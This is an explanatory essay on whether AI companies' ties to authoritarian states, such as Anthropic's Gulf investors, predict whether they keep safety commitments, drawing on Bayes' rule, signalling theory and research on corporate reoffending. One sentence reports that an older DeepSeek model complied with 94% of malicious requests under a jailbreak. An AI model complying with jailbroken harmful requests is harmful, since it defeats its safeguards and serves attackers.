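# What past ties to authoritarian states show about an organisation's future conduct

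## What is a tie to an authoritarian state, and what is it said to show?

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, argued in its policy paper *2028* that democracies must lead in AI rather than authoritarian regimes. Two weeks later it announced a funding round whose investors included MGX, an Abu Dhabi firm chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, the American investigative news site The Intercept called this a double standard and said Anthropic was as "ethically flexible" as its competitors.

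Companies that build advanced AI have taken money from authoritarian states and built data centres there, and some of their leaders once worked for firms based in such states. Critics conclude from these ties that the companies lack integrity, meaning the readiness to act on a stated principle even when doing so is against their interests. They also conclude that the companies will not keep their safety commitments, which are public statements of what a developer will or will not do to limit the dangers of its systems. Others reply that such ties are a poor guide to what an organisation will do.

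A tie is any past or present dealing with an authoritarian government or a firm it controls, including a plan that the organisation seriously considered but never carried out. The category is broad, and some of the disagreement about what ties show arises because people have different kinds of tie in mind.

### Which states count as authoritarian

An authoritarian state is one whose rulers cannot lose power through free elections and which suppresses opposition. In practice, published indices are used to decide which states qualify. One of the best known is Freedom in the World, the annual report of Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation. Its analysts award each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions (Freedom House, 2026). Ten questions concern political rights, such as whether the head of government came to office through free and fair elections, and fifteen concern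 civil liberties, such as whether the courts are independent. The analysts can also subtract up to four points from the political rights score for forced demographic change, so that score can be negative. The political rights and civil liberties scores together determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

The scores below come from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. The freedom scores cover events in 2025, and the internet scores are part of a separate Freedom House report. Singapore and the United States are included for comparison.

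| Country | Total (of 100) | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | Internet freedom (of 100) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | −2 | 11 | 9 | Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 1 | 8 | 25 | Not Free |
| UAE | 18 | 5 | 13 | 28 | Not Free |
| Qatar | 25 | 7 | 18 | not covered | Not Free |
| Singapore | 48 | 19 | 29 | 53 | Partly Free |
| United States | 81 | 32 | 49 | 73 | Free |

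The Gulf monarchies are clearly authoritarian. The UAE bans political parties, and all executive, legislative and judicial authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers, according to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026). Qatar's emir holds all executive and legislative authority and ultimately controls the judiciary, according to Freedom House's *Qatar* (2026). The Intercept relies on Freedom House's score of 18 for the UAE, even though it describes Freedom House as backed by the US State Department, which might suggest an American slant. Freedom House states that the annual report receives no government funding.

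Singapore is a harder case. Its sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a state owns), GIC, led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round, according to *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* (2026). The Intercept's article on the company's authoritarian investors does not mention GIC. A critic who goes by Freedom House's status can defend that omission, but one who objects to money from undemocratic governments in general has to explain where the objection stops. The boundaries between Freedom House's categories are also a little arbitrary. Turkey and Pakistan both total 32, but Turkey is rated Not Free and Pakistan Partly Free because status depends on how the points split between the two subtotals.

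A country's Freedom House score is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular tie is. Freedom House's analysts assess conditions within a country's borders, so the score is not designed to capture what a government does to its critics abroad or which surveillance tools it exports. One score also covers the whole country. An Emirati hospital and a firm run by the Emirati intelligence chief both come from a state that scores 18, but a deal with the firm raises worries that a deal with the hospital does not. The score also does not measure technical capacity. China and Saudi Arabia both score 9, but Anthropic concentrates on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) because it considers that regime the most able to use advanced AI to entrench its rule. Freedom House concedes that some subjectivity is unavoidable and that countries within one category can differ widely.

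### Kinds of tie

Ties differ in how much the organisation chose them and how much control it had afterwards. A past job is the weakest case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked for the Chinese company Baidu years before he co-founded Anthropic, so Anthropic had no part in that decision. An advisory seat is also a person's decision and doesn't commit the organisation's products or money. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, sat on the board of Neom, a planned city in Saudi Arabia, and left in protest at the Saudi state's murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, as Powers (2026) recounts in *Nvidia in the Gulf*.

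When an organisation takes a minority investment, it decides whose money to accept. Anthropic accepted money from MGX and from the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. But organisations have more choice over some investors than others. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, acquired Anthropic shares in 2024 by buying a holding from FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, as Powers notes, so Anthropic was not the seller. Anthropic's shares have traded on a stock exchange since November 2026, and a listed company has little say over who buys its shares.

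Infrastructure creates a stronger tie, because a company can't take a data centre with it if it leaves. OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank are working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on Stargate, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in the emirate, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). Adapting a product to censorship or surveillance takes the most deliberate work, since the organisation's own engineers build what the government wants. For example, Google filtered its search results in China from 2006 to 2010.

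Google is also an example of a company that considered a plan and dropped it. It later developed Dragonfly, another censored search engine for China, but abandoned it before launch. Its leaders were willing to start the project, and unless an observer knows whether they stopped because of conscience, staff protests or bad press, the episode could count for or against the company.

It can be unclear whether a firm is "under the control" of a government. Powers describes MGX as predominantly state-owned. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* points out that MGX, unlike a traditional sovereign wealth fund, raises much of its capital from outside investors in Asia, Europe and elsewhere. Both descriptions can be true, but a tie depends on who makes the decisions. Even with outside investors, MGX's chairman is still Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling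 family who also runs the country's national security.

A tie to an authoritarian state is harder to interpret when a company was founded there, because the company did not choose the tie in the way a company founded elsewhere would. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI developers, are subject to Chinese law because their founders built them in China. Anthropic describes Chinese AI laboratories as under the jurisdiction and control of the Chinese Communist Party. If that is right, it strongly affects what the laboratories could refuse to do, but it is not evidence about whether their founders are honest.

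Anthropic's paper also includes evidence about conduct rather than ties. Only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an older DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has an interest in the comparison, but figures like these would count against a developer in any country, whatever its ties.

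### Character, leverage and inconsistency

Critics draw three separate conclusions from ties, often in the same paragraph.

The character inference treats a tie as evidence of what an organisation's leaders will do for gain. Anthropic's critics have unusually direct material for this inference, because Amodei described his motive himself. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that, in a 2025 message to staff obtained by Wired, he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle on which to run a business. He acknowledged that the investment would enrich dictators and called that "a real downside", but went ahead because he saw a benefit in having access to the capital.

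A hostile reader sees a man who knowingly does wrong for money, while a friendlier one sees a man who openly admits the drawbacks and judges them worth accepting. Inferring his future conduct from either reading requires assuming that he would weigh other decisions the same way, but a leader who lets a dictator profit from his company's shares might still refuse to release a dangerous model for the same sum. The tie also does little to distinguish the leading American developers, because MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

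Leverage is the power an investor, host government or customer has to influence a company because the company depends on it. Honest people can be subject to leverage, so the leverage inference requires no judgement about anyone's motives. According to The Intercept, Amodei acknowledged in the same memo that Gulf investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company.

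Votes do not seem to give MGX much power over Anthropic. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that, according to the company's stock-market filing, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the voting power on most matters, while an independent trust elects the majority of the board. Money is a more plausible source of power, since a company that expects to need more of it has a reason to keep a rich shareholder content. The Intercept thought MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited. MGX has since described itself to The National as one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, with an unrealised gain of roughly $20 billion, so its stake now seems unlikely to be small in dollar terms. But Anthropic can also turn to other backers, including Amazon, which has invested at least $13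 billion, and Google, which has committed up to $40 billion.

The inconsistency inference has two steps. The first is that the tie contradicts a principle the organisation professes, and the second is that this casts doubt on its other professed principles. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, takes the first step in The Intercept. He says partial ownership by Abu Dhabi suggests that Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments are more a cynical policy position than a sincere conviction. He does not extend this doubt to the company's promises about safety.

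Whether there is a contradiction depends on what the principle covers. Anthropic states its policy as limiting the ability of authoritarian regimes to develop and deploy AI, through export controls on chips and protection of American models against copying. Selling shares to a Gulf fund does not literally breach that policy, but this defence is lawyerly and has two weaknesses. First, Semafor reports that Anthropic initially ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds and then reversed itself, so the sale conflicts most clearly with its own earlier refusal. Second, The Intercept examined internet address records and found that G42 and MGX had configured their systems to give staff access to Anthropic's tools, which suggests but does not prove that they use them. Anthropic declined to comment. If the firms do use Claude for state purposes, the principle as Anthropic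 words it applies directly.

The second step is the weaker one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), the company's prospectus states that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost revenue as a result. This is Anthropic's own account, but it suggests that a company that gave way on Gulf money held to a different principle despite the loss. People and firms often rank their principles like this, so a critic who finds that they compromised on a low-ranked one has learned little about the rest.

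A tie can therefore support one inference without supporting the others. A developer founded in China may be exposed to heavy government leverage, but where it was founded is not evidence of its founders' characters. An abandoned plan gives the foreign government no leverage over the company, though it may be evidence about the leaders who drew it up. A chip maker that has never professed a view about dictatorships is not being inconsistent when it sells to one, but it may come to depend on that customer. Anthropic's ties to Gulf investors are fair evidence of inconsistency with its earlier refusal, contestable evidence about character, and weak evidence of control through votes.

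### Blame and prediction

Much of the writing on these deals is moral criticism, which can be right without forecasting anything. It judges people by what they did, what they knew and what else they could have done. Predicting an organisation's conduct requires knowing whether the leaders, incentives and dependence that led to the original act are still in place.

Suppose a company's founders once sold surveillance software to a dictatorship, but they have all since left and the company has closed that business. The sale was still wrong, but it is almost useless for predicting what the present managers will do. A lawful deal can be far more informative. According to Powers, the US Commerce Department cleared G42 in November 2025 to acquire tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia servers for the Stargate cluster. One can expect OpenAI to take some account of the Emirati government's wishes for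 as long as it relies on that cluster, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

Both sides tend to miss that an excuse for a past tie can also be a reason to expect another. If a company took Gulf money because it needed more capital than it could easily find elsewhere, that need lessens the blame but also makes the company more likely to take such money again. Anthropic's record fits this. Amodei's memo gave access to capital as the reason, and Darasha reports in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* that the Qatar Investment Authority then invested in September 2025, in February 2026 and again in the $65 billion round of May 2026. Anyone who read the memo in 2025 could have forecast the later rounds with some confidence, but would have had much less basis for forecasting whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model.

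## When does a past tie count as evidence?

A past tie is evidence that an organisation is unreliable only if unreliable organisations are more likely to have such a tie than reliable ones. Here, a reliable organisation is one that keeps its safety commitments even when doing so is expensive. Gulf money is therefore a reason to doubt that Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model only if unreliable organisations are more likely than reliable ones to take it. If both are equally likely to take it, the tie shouldn't change anyone's view of Anthropic's reliability, however distasteful the partner.

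A past tie to a dictatorship is evidence that a company is unscrupulous if scrupulous companies form such ties less often. Critics tend to explain why an unscrupulous company would take a dictator's money without asking how often a scrupulous one would take it too. Defenders sometimes reply that a scrupulous company could have made the same deal, but that shows only that the tie isn't proof.

An observer can count a tie as evidence that a company is unreliable without knowing whether the tie led to the unreliability or resulted from it. Unscrupulous leaders may seek out rich autocrats, or dependence on an autocrat may make leaders who started with good intentions less scrupulous. Either process would make ties more common among unreliable companies.

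### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that determines how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Write U for "the organisation is unreliable", R for "it is reliable" and T for "it has the tie". P(T | U) is then the probability that an organisation has the tie if it is unreliable. The rule is:

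P(U | T) / P(R | T) = [P(T | U) / P(T | R)] × [P(U) / P(R)]

The last term, P(U) / P(R), is the prior odds, meaning how likely the observer thought unreliability was, compared with reliability, before learning of the tie. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how common unreliability is in the group the organisation belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a doctor who considers how common each disorder is among people like the patient before looking at the test results.

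The middle term, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the tie if the organisation is unreliable divided by the probability of the tie if it is reliable. A ratio above 1 is evidence of unreliability, a ratio below 1 is evidence of reliability, and a ratio of 1 means the tie is irrelevant. Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds gives the posterior odds on the left, which are the odds of unreliability the observer should assign after learning of the tie. The corresponding probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 give a probability of 3/4.

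The probability that an unreliable company has a past tie, P(T | U), is easy to confuse with the probability that a company with a past tie is unreliable, P(U | T). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, 57% of the people who died in 2000 were senior citizens, but that doesn't mean 57% of senior citizens died that year. Similarly, if 90% of unreliable companies have a tie, a company with the tie is not necessarily 90% likely to be unreliable.

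### Three illustrative cases

The percentages in these examples are illustrative, and nobody should read them as estimates. In each case the observer starts with even odds.

If 90% of unreliable firms and 80% of reliable firms have a certain tie, the likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125. Learning that a firm has the tie would then raise the probability that it is unreliable from 50% to about 53%.

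Suppose that 30% of reliable firms and 10% of unreliable firms would refuse a lucrative offer from an authoritarian state. A refusal is three times as likely from a reliable firm, so it raises the probability that a firm is reliable from 50% to 75%.

If 40% of unreliable firms and 5% of reliable firms break a rule they wrote for themselves, an unreliable firm is 8 times as likely to break one. A breach then raises the probability that a firm is unreliable from 50% to about 89%.

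The table adds what an observer should conclude from the opposite observation in each case.

| Observation | Unreliable firms | Reliable firms | Ratio (unreliable to reliable) | Probability of unreliability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the tie | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Lacks the tie | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Refuses the money | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Accepts the money | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 56% |
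| Breaks its own rule | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
| Keeps its own rule | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 39% |

An observer cannot use a tie that nearly every competitor has, such as investment from MGX, to rank the competitors. If the tie is equally strong evidence about each company, learning of it multiplies all their odds of being reliable by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. The tie may count slightly against the whole group. To rank the companies, the observer needs details that differ between them, such as how much money each took and what it gave in return.

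A refusal can also be much more informative than an acceptance. In the second example, refusing moves the probability by 25 percentage points, while accepting moves it by only about 6, because most firms of both kinds accept. If most firms turned such money down, acceptance would be more informative.

The broken rule is the strongest evidence of the three because reliable firms almost never break their rules, whereas many of them have distasteful partners. This holds even though fewer than half of the unreliable firms break their rules and nine in ten of them have the tie. However, a company that writes precise rules has more chances to break one than a company that writes vague ones. A fair observer therefore compares it with firms whose rules are equally precise, since otherwise companies would do best by promising nothing definite.

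The starting odds also matter. Someone who thinks a company is only 10% likely to be unreliable has prior odds of 1 to 9. The broken rule raises that probability to 47% (odds of 8 to 9), and the tie raises it to 11%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the company because they started with different odds.

### Why talk is cheap and refusals can be costly

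An AI company can easily announce that it puts safety first. Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoffs. Such a message can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding or an undemanding job. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she will tell the truth about her ability and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

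A company's assurance that it will keep its promises is weak evidence that it will. Reliable and unreliable companies both want customers, recruits and regulators to trust them, so both are about equally likely to give this assurance (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

Many statements fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. It shows that the speaker will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that messages can be more informative when the two parties' interests are more alike.

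Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a formula for a simple version, which one can apply to an AI company. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the company knows the figure but wants the public to believe it is 0.1 higher. The public can't trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it, but it can trust a statement that the figure is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". It would infer an average of 0.15 from "below 0.3" and 0.65 from "above 0.3". A company whose true figure is 0.3 wants the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both averages, so it gains nothing by switching statements. A company below 0.3 does better to admit it, because claiming "above 0.3" would exaggerate by more than it wants. If companies wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, however, the public would learn nothing from what they said.

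AI companies share some interests with the public, since no company wants its own model to cause a disaster. Their broad warnings about danger are therefore more credible than their precise reassurances. Game theory is also somewhat too cynical. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than it predicts, and that listeners usually start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

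Actions may be credible when words are not. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see job applicants' education but not their productivity. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education does not improve anyone's work, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker only 0.5, counting effort as well as money. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker who gets the education is left with 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would have without it. A more productive worker who gets it is left with 1.25, which is more than 1. Only the more productive workers gain from getting the education, so the employer can use it to tell the two groups apart.

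Education separates the better workers from the others because it costs the better ones less. If it cost everyone the same, both kinds would make the same choice. The requirement also has to be high enough. If half the workers are of each kind, there can be a stable outcome in which employers require only 0.4 units of education, everyone meets the requirement, and employers can't tell the two kinds apart. A safety pledge that every developer can easily sign is uninformative for the same reason.

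Refusing an autocrat's money can be a costly signal of reliability if it meets Spence's condition, which is that refusing must be a smaller sacrifice for a reliable company than for an unreliable one. A billion dollars is worth the same to both, but the sacrifice can still differ for two reasons. Leaders who care about their principles would feel worse about accepting, so they give up less by refusing. A company that intends to keep its promises can also expect to profit from a trustworthy reputation for longer than one that will lose it the first time keeping a promise is expensive. AI companies can build such a reputation because they deal with the same investors and governments repeatedly, whereas Spence's job applicants are in the market too rarely to do so.

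When a company refuses an offer, it sacrifices the difference between that offer and its next best alternative. A company that refuses $5 billion gives up little if another investor will provide the same sum on nearly the same terms. It also gives up little if its own government would have blocked the deal, or if it expects the publicity to bring in more business than it lost. A company that later changes its mind, as Anthropic did about Gulf money, has sacrificed only what it lost by waiting.

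A written rule carries little weight by itself, but it becomes more credible when its author stands to lose something by breaking it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point about governments, which can make their pledges on AI credible by accepting political, reputational or financial losses if they back down. A company does something similar when it publishes a rule precise enough for outsiders to tell when the company has broken it.

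Spence also separates signals, which people can alter, from "indices", which they can't. He notes that people can't change a criminal or service record after the fact, and the same is true of a past tie. A company can refuse a deal today to impress an audience, but it can't undo one it has already made, so its history is harder to manipulate than its current gestures.

### Errors in weighing ties

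A common error is to count several reports of a single deal as separate pieces of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that likelihood ratios can be multiplied together when the pieces of evidence are independent of one another under each hypothesis. Five articles about one funding round are not independent in this way. A reader who applied the ratio of 1.125 once for each article would put the probability of unreliability at 64%, although the deal justifies only 53%. With a ratio of 2, the same mistake would give 97% instead of 67%.

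Further reports can make it more certain that a deal took place if the reporters have separate sources. But The Decoder and The Intercept drew on the same leaked memo when they reported Amodei's reasons for taking Gulf money, so their articles are little more than one piece of evidence about what he thought.

Repeated deals are a subtler case, because each one really is a new event. A critic might want to count all three of the Qatar Investment Authority's investments in Anthropic in full. However, a company that has accepted an investor once is likely to accept it again, whether or not it is reliable. The correct ratio for the second deal takes the first as given:

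P(second deal | U, first deal) / P(second deal | R, first deal)

If 95% of unreliable firms and 90% of reliable firms that accepted one deal would accept another, the ratio for the second deal is about 1.06. The first deal, with a ratio of 1.125, had already raised the probability that the firm is unreliable to 53%, and the second raises it to 54%.

Another error is to choose the comparison group to suit the conclusion. Suppose 10% of unreliable technology firms and 4% of reliable ones have taken money from a Gulf state. Unreliable firms are then 2.5 times as likely to have taken it, so learning that a firm did raises the probability that it is unreliable from 50% to 71%. Among developers of the most advanced AI, which need far more capital, the figures might be 90% and 80%, as in the first example, and the probability would rise only to 53%. A critic can choose the wide group and a defender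 the narrow one without either making an arithmetic mistake.

The most useful comparison group is firms that had a similar opportunity and a similar need for money. A small software company that never received an offer from Abu Dhabi has not shown restraint. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, too few to give reliable percentages, so an observer may also have to look at other industries that need a lot of capital. It helps to choose the group before checking which firms have the tie.

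People also keep counting a tie after direct evidence has made it redundant. In Spence's model, the employer relies on education because it can't observe productivity when hiring. Once the employer has learned how well someone works, it no longer needs to consider the degree. The same is true of ties that matter only as clues to a hidden trait. Once an observer can see the trait directly, the tie's likelihood ratio falls to 1, because reliable and unreliable companies with the same trait are equally likely to have the tie.

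Suppose a tie has a ratio of 2 because it suggests that a company's leaders put money before principle. Internal documents then show clearly that they don't, and this evidence favours reliability by 8 to 1. If the documents settle the question that made the tie relevant, the tie no longer counts, and the probability of unreliability is 11%, starting from even odds. An observer who still counts the tie gets 20%. The same error can make a company look more reliable than it is, if its admirers keep citing an old refusal of money after the company has shown directly that it will break its promises for profit.

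Direct evidence about an organisation's character is seldom conclusive. An organisation that kept one promise may break the next, so a past tie may still carry some weight. Such evidence also doesn't settle worries about leverage. If a company kept its commitments before it came to depend on a foreign government, its record doesn't show what it will do under that government's pressure.

### Reasoning from rough numbers

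The main difficulty is that nobody seems to have measured these probabilities for AI companies. There are few leading developers, and they have rarely had to keep a safety commitment publicly at great expense, so observers can't confidently tell which are reliable. The record of refusals is also incomplete, because a company may turn down an offer without disclosing it. Research from other industries on whether past misconduct predicts later misconduct can narrow the guesses but can't replace data on AI companies.

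The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that upper and lower bounds on the ratios and the prior odds can be enough to support a conclusion without exact figures. Suppose the prior probability of unreliability is between 30% and 50%, the ratio for a common tie is between 1 and 1.5, and the ratio for a broken rule is between 4 and 16. The probability of unreliability is then between 30% and 60% given the tie, and between 63% and 94% given the broken rule. Even with ranges this wide, the broken rule is the more serious evidence. But the ranges are too wide to show whether a company with the tie is more likely to be reliable than not.

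A tie that nearly all comparable companies have can only be weak evidence that one of them is unreliable. The probability that a company with the tie is unreliable cannot exceed the prior probability that a company is unreliable, divided by the share of comparable companies that have the tie. Calculating this limit does not require knowing which companies are reliable. If the prior is 50% and 85% of companies have the tie, the probability is at most 59%, even if every unreliable company has it. If only 5% have the tie, the formula gives no useful limit, so the tie could be very strong evidence or none at all. It therefore makes sense to spend more effort investigating unusual ties, such as building a surveillance tool to order, than ties that most of the industry shares.

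By the same arithmetic, to conclude from a tie that a company is probably unreliable, a critic who starts from a 10% probability has to assume a likelihood ratio above 9. The ratio cannot be that high if more than one in nine reliable companies has the tie.

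## Does past misconduct predict later misconduct in companies and executives?

Executives and companies that have broken rules before are more likely than others to break them again, but past misconduct is an imperfect predictor. In the most detailed study of executives, four out of five who led fraudulent companies had a clean record. The evidence comes mainly from accounting fraud, price-fixing, pollution and workplace safety, where regulators keep records that researchers can follow for years.

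### Executives with a legal record

In *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (2015), Davidson, Dey and Smith studied whether executives who had broken the law in private life were more likely to commit accounting fraud. Their 2012 working paper has the same conclusions and gives the method and figures in detail.

The researchers started with companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, had acted against for false accounts. This left them with 109 companies whose fraud began between 1992 and 2004. They paired each one with a company from the same broad industry that had no such case but a similar estimated risk of fraud, based on its size, debt, share price and chief executive's age. Licensed private investigators then searched official databases for the executives' convictions, which ranged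 from speeding to domestic violence. The main analysis counted only convictions from before the year the fraud began.

At the fraudulent companies, 20% of chief executives had a record, compared with 4.5% at the others. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, well above that of a tie to an authoritarian state that nearly every competitor shares. Twelve chief executives at the fraudulent companies had committed a serious offence, such as drink-driving or a drug felony, and none at the other companies had.

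Even so, a chief executive with a record is probably not running a fraud, because fraud is uncommon. If 2% of comparable companies commit this kind of fraud (an assumed figure), a chief executive's record raises the probability to about 8%, and a clean record lowers it to about 1.7%. A board that rejected every candidate with a record would turn away about eleven who would not have led a fraudulent company for each one who would, and would still miss most frauds. Davidson and colleagues warn that their sample can't show how large the effect is among American public companies in general.

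An executive's record predicted their own conduct much better than anyone else's. In the matched sample, companies whose chief executive had a record were about 120% more likely to begin a fraud in the next year. The probability that the SEC would name the chief executive as a perpetrator was 647% higher. But a chief executive's record did not predict fraud by other insiders. It also did not predict honest mistakes in the accounts. At companies that made such mistakes, 8% of chief executives had a record, compared with 7% at companies that did not.

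Fraudulent companies may differ from honest ones in ways the matching missed, so the researchers also compared the chief executive with the chief financial officer within each of 75 fraudulent companies, since the two worked under the same business pressures. The SEC was 42% more likely to name an executive with a record than one without. Excluding the 14 companies where the SEC named neither executive, the figure was 25%. These percentages are smaller than those from the comparison between companies, partly because the SEC named more than half of all the executives in this group, which leaves less room for a difference. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the person matters as well as the company.

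The percentages correspond to only about 22 chief executives of the fraudulent companies who had a record and five at the other companies. Three more in the second group would have lowered the ratio from 4.4 to below 3. The study also includes only frauds that the SEC detected and pursued. People with convictions may be worse at avoiding detection, so some of the difference may reflect carelessness rather than dishonesty. The researchers controlled for press coverage and other kinds of visibility, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

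### Do managers take their habits with them?

Bertrand and Schoar found in 2003 that managers behave in a recognisable way wherever they work, at least in business policy. Davidson and colleagues summarise the result as significant "manager fixed effects" on investment, financing, organisational strategy and performance. A manager fixed effect is the part of a company's behaviour associated with a particular manager after accounting for the company itself.

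The main objection is that companies choose their managers. A board that already wants to borrow heavily and buy up rivals will look for someone who has done so elsewhere. It then looks as if the manager brought the policy, although the board would have pursued it anyway. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this matching makes the effect of executives hard to isolate, and they cite evidence from psychological tests that executives with certain traits join certain kinds of company.

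This objection matters less if the aim is only to forecast. When a company hires a known risk-taker, it is reasonable to expect the company to take risks, whether the board or the manager first wanted them. The objection is also weaker when a manager founds a company, because no board selected the founder to carry out an existing plan. But a taste for debt or acquisitions is very different from a willingness to break promises, so Bertrand and Schoar's result supports inferences about integrity only indirectly.

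### Companies that reoffend

For companies, the best overview is *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 33 studies from the United States, Europe and Australia, each covering at least five years. Many of the "offences" in these studies are breaches of regulations rather than crimes in the ordinary sense.

A small group of companies accounts for much of the offending. Among 567 Dutch companies in the chemical sector, 11% committed 34% of the violations that inspectors found between 2007 and 2021. In a British study of environmental offences, 528 of 2,952 companies (18%) committed half the violations. An American study published in 2025 tracked alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anti-competitive behaviour and environmental offences at 3,385 companies from 1996 to 2013. Nearly 85% of the companies never or almost never faced a case,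 12.5% did occasionally and 2.9% did often, though even the frequent offenders improved over the period.

Several of the studies found that earlier violations predict later ones. A study of workplace safety at 55 paper, oil and steel companies also found that companies with more past violations had more later ones than other companies did. It looks like an exception because, when the same companies were followed over time, past violations were associated with fewer offences in later years. Both findings can be true, since a company may improve after a penalty and still be worse than its competitors. A bad record is therefore relevant when choosing between companies, but judging whether a particular company has reformed requires evidence of what it did afterwards.

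Some of the apparent persistence comes from how regulators work. Kluin and colleagues point out that inspectors who find a serious violation return to check whether the company has fixed it, and they may find new problems then. Company size can also distort comparisons. Among one set of American manufacturers, firms with more facilities had more violations in total but a lower rate of offending. A count of scandals would make the largest firms look worst even if they were more careful than average.

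A company's record also becomes less predictive when its leadership changes. One reviewed study of antitrust cases between 1928 and 1981 found that companies offended less after replacing their chief executive. This fits the finding that an executive's record mainly predicts that executive's own fraud.

It is much less clear whether one kind of misconduct predicts another, which matters to anyone who wants to infer broken safety promises from other behaviour. Most of the studies covered a single type of offence or combined all types into one measure. Only one analysed several types separately, and it found that mostly the same factors predicted all of them, with some exceptions for antitrust. Kluin and colleagues also describe a reanalysis of 1,415 violations by 582 companies, which scored how varied the offences were in each industry. Scores ranged from 0.42 in oil refining to 0.95 in metal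 products, with higher scores meaning more variety, and offending was fairly varied in most industries. However, an industry with varied offences may still contain companies that each repeat a single offence. The review found only limited evidence that individual companies commit many types of offence.

### Reoffending after a settlement

American prosecutors often settle criminal cases against companies without a conviction. In a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, the company typically pays a fine and promises reforms, and prosecutors drop or never file the charges if it keeps to the terms. Like a safety commitment, such an agreement includes a promise of future good conduct, but a prosecutor can enforce this one.

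Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a 2019 report by an American advocacy group, identified 38 companies that faced new federal criminal enforcement after signing one of these agreements. Of these, 24 received at least one further agreement and 25 pleaded guilty to subsequent crimes. Twelve faced the new enforcement while an earlier agreement was still in force. Across 535 agreements since 1992, the Justice Department penalised companies only seven times for breaking a promise not to reoffend. Public Citizen concludes that the agreements fail to deter further crime.

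The count shows only that some very large companies broke the law repeatedly and that prosecutors seldom punished them for breaching an agreement. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these companies would have behaved better after a conviction. A new case also doesn't always involve a new offence. Lawyers at the firm Morrison Foerster argue, in an article summarised by the firm (2026), that many repeat antitrust cases concern overlapping conspiracies that a company disclosed once it was under investigation. Lawyers who advise companies have an interest in that reading, but the distinction is sound. If a company rigged two markets in the same years and prosecutors dealt with them one after the other, the second case doesn't show that the company ignored its first punishment.

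Counts of repeat offenders can also be too low. According to Hausfeld's *99 Antitrust Problems*, another law firm's review, some scholars want to include companies that collude in different markets and jurisdictions, or whose earlier offence is too old to count under the official rules. By a strict definition, such a company is a first-time offender even if it has colluded for decades.

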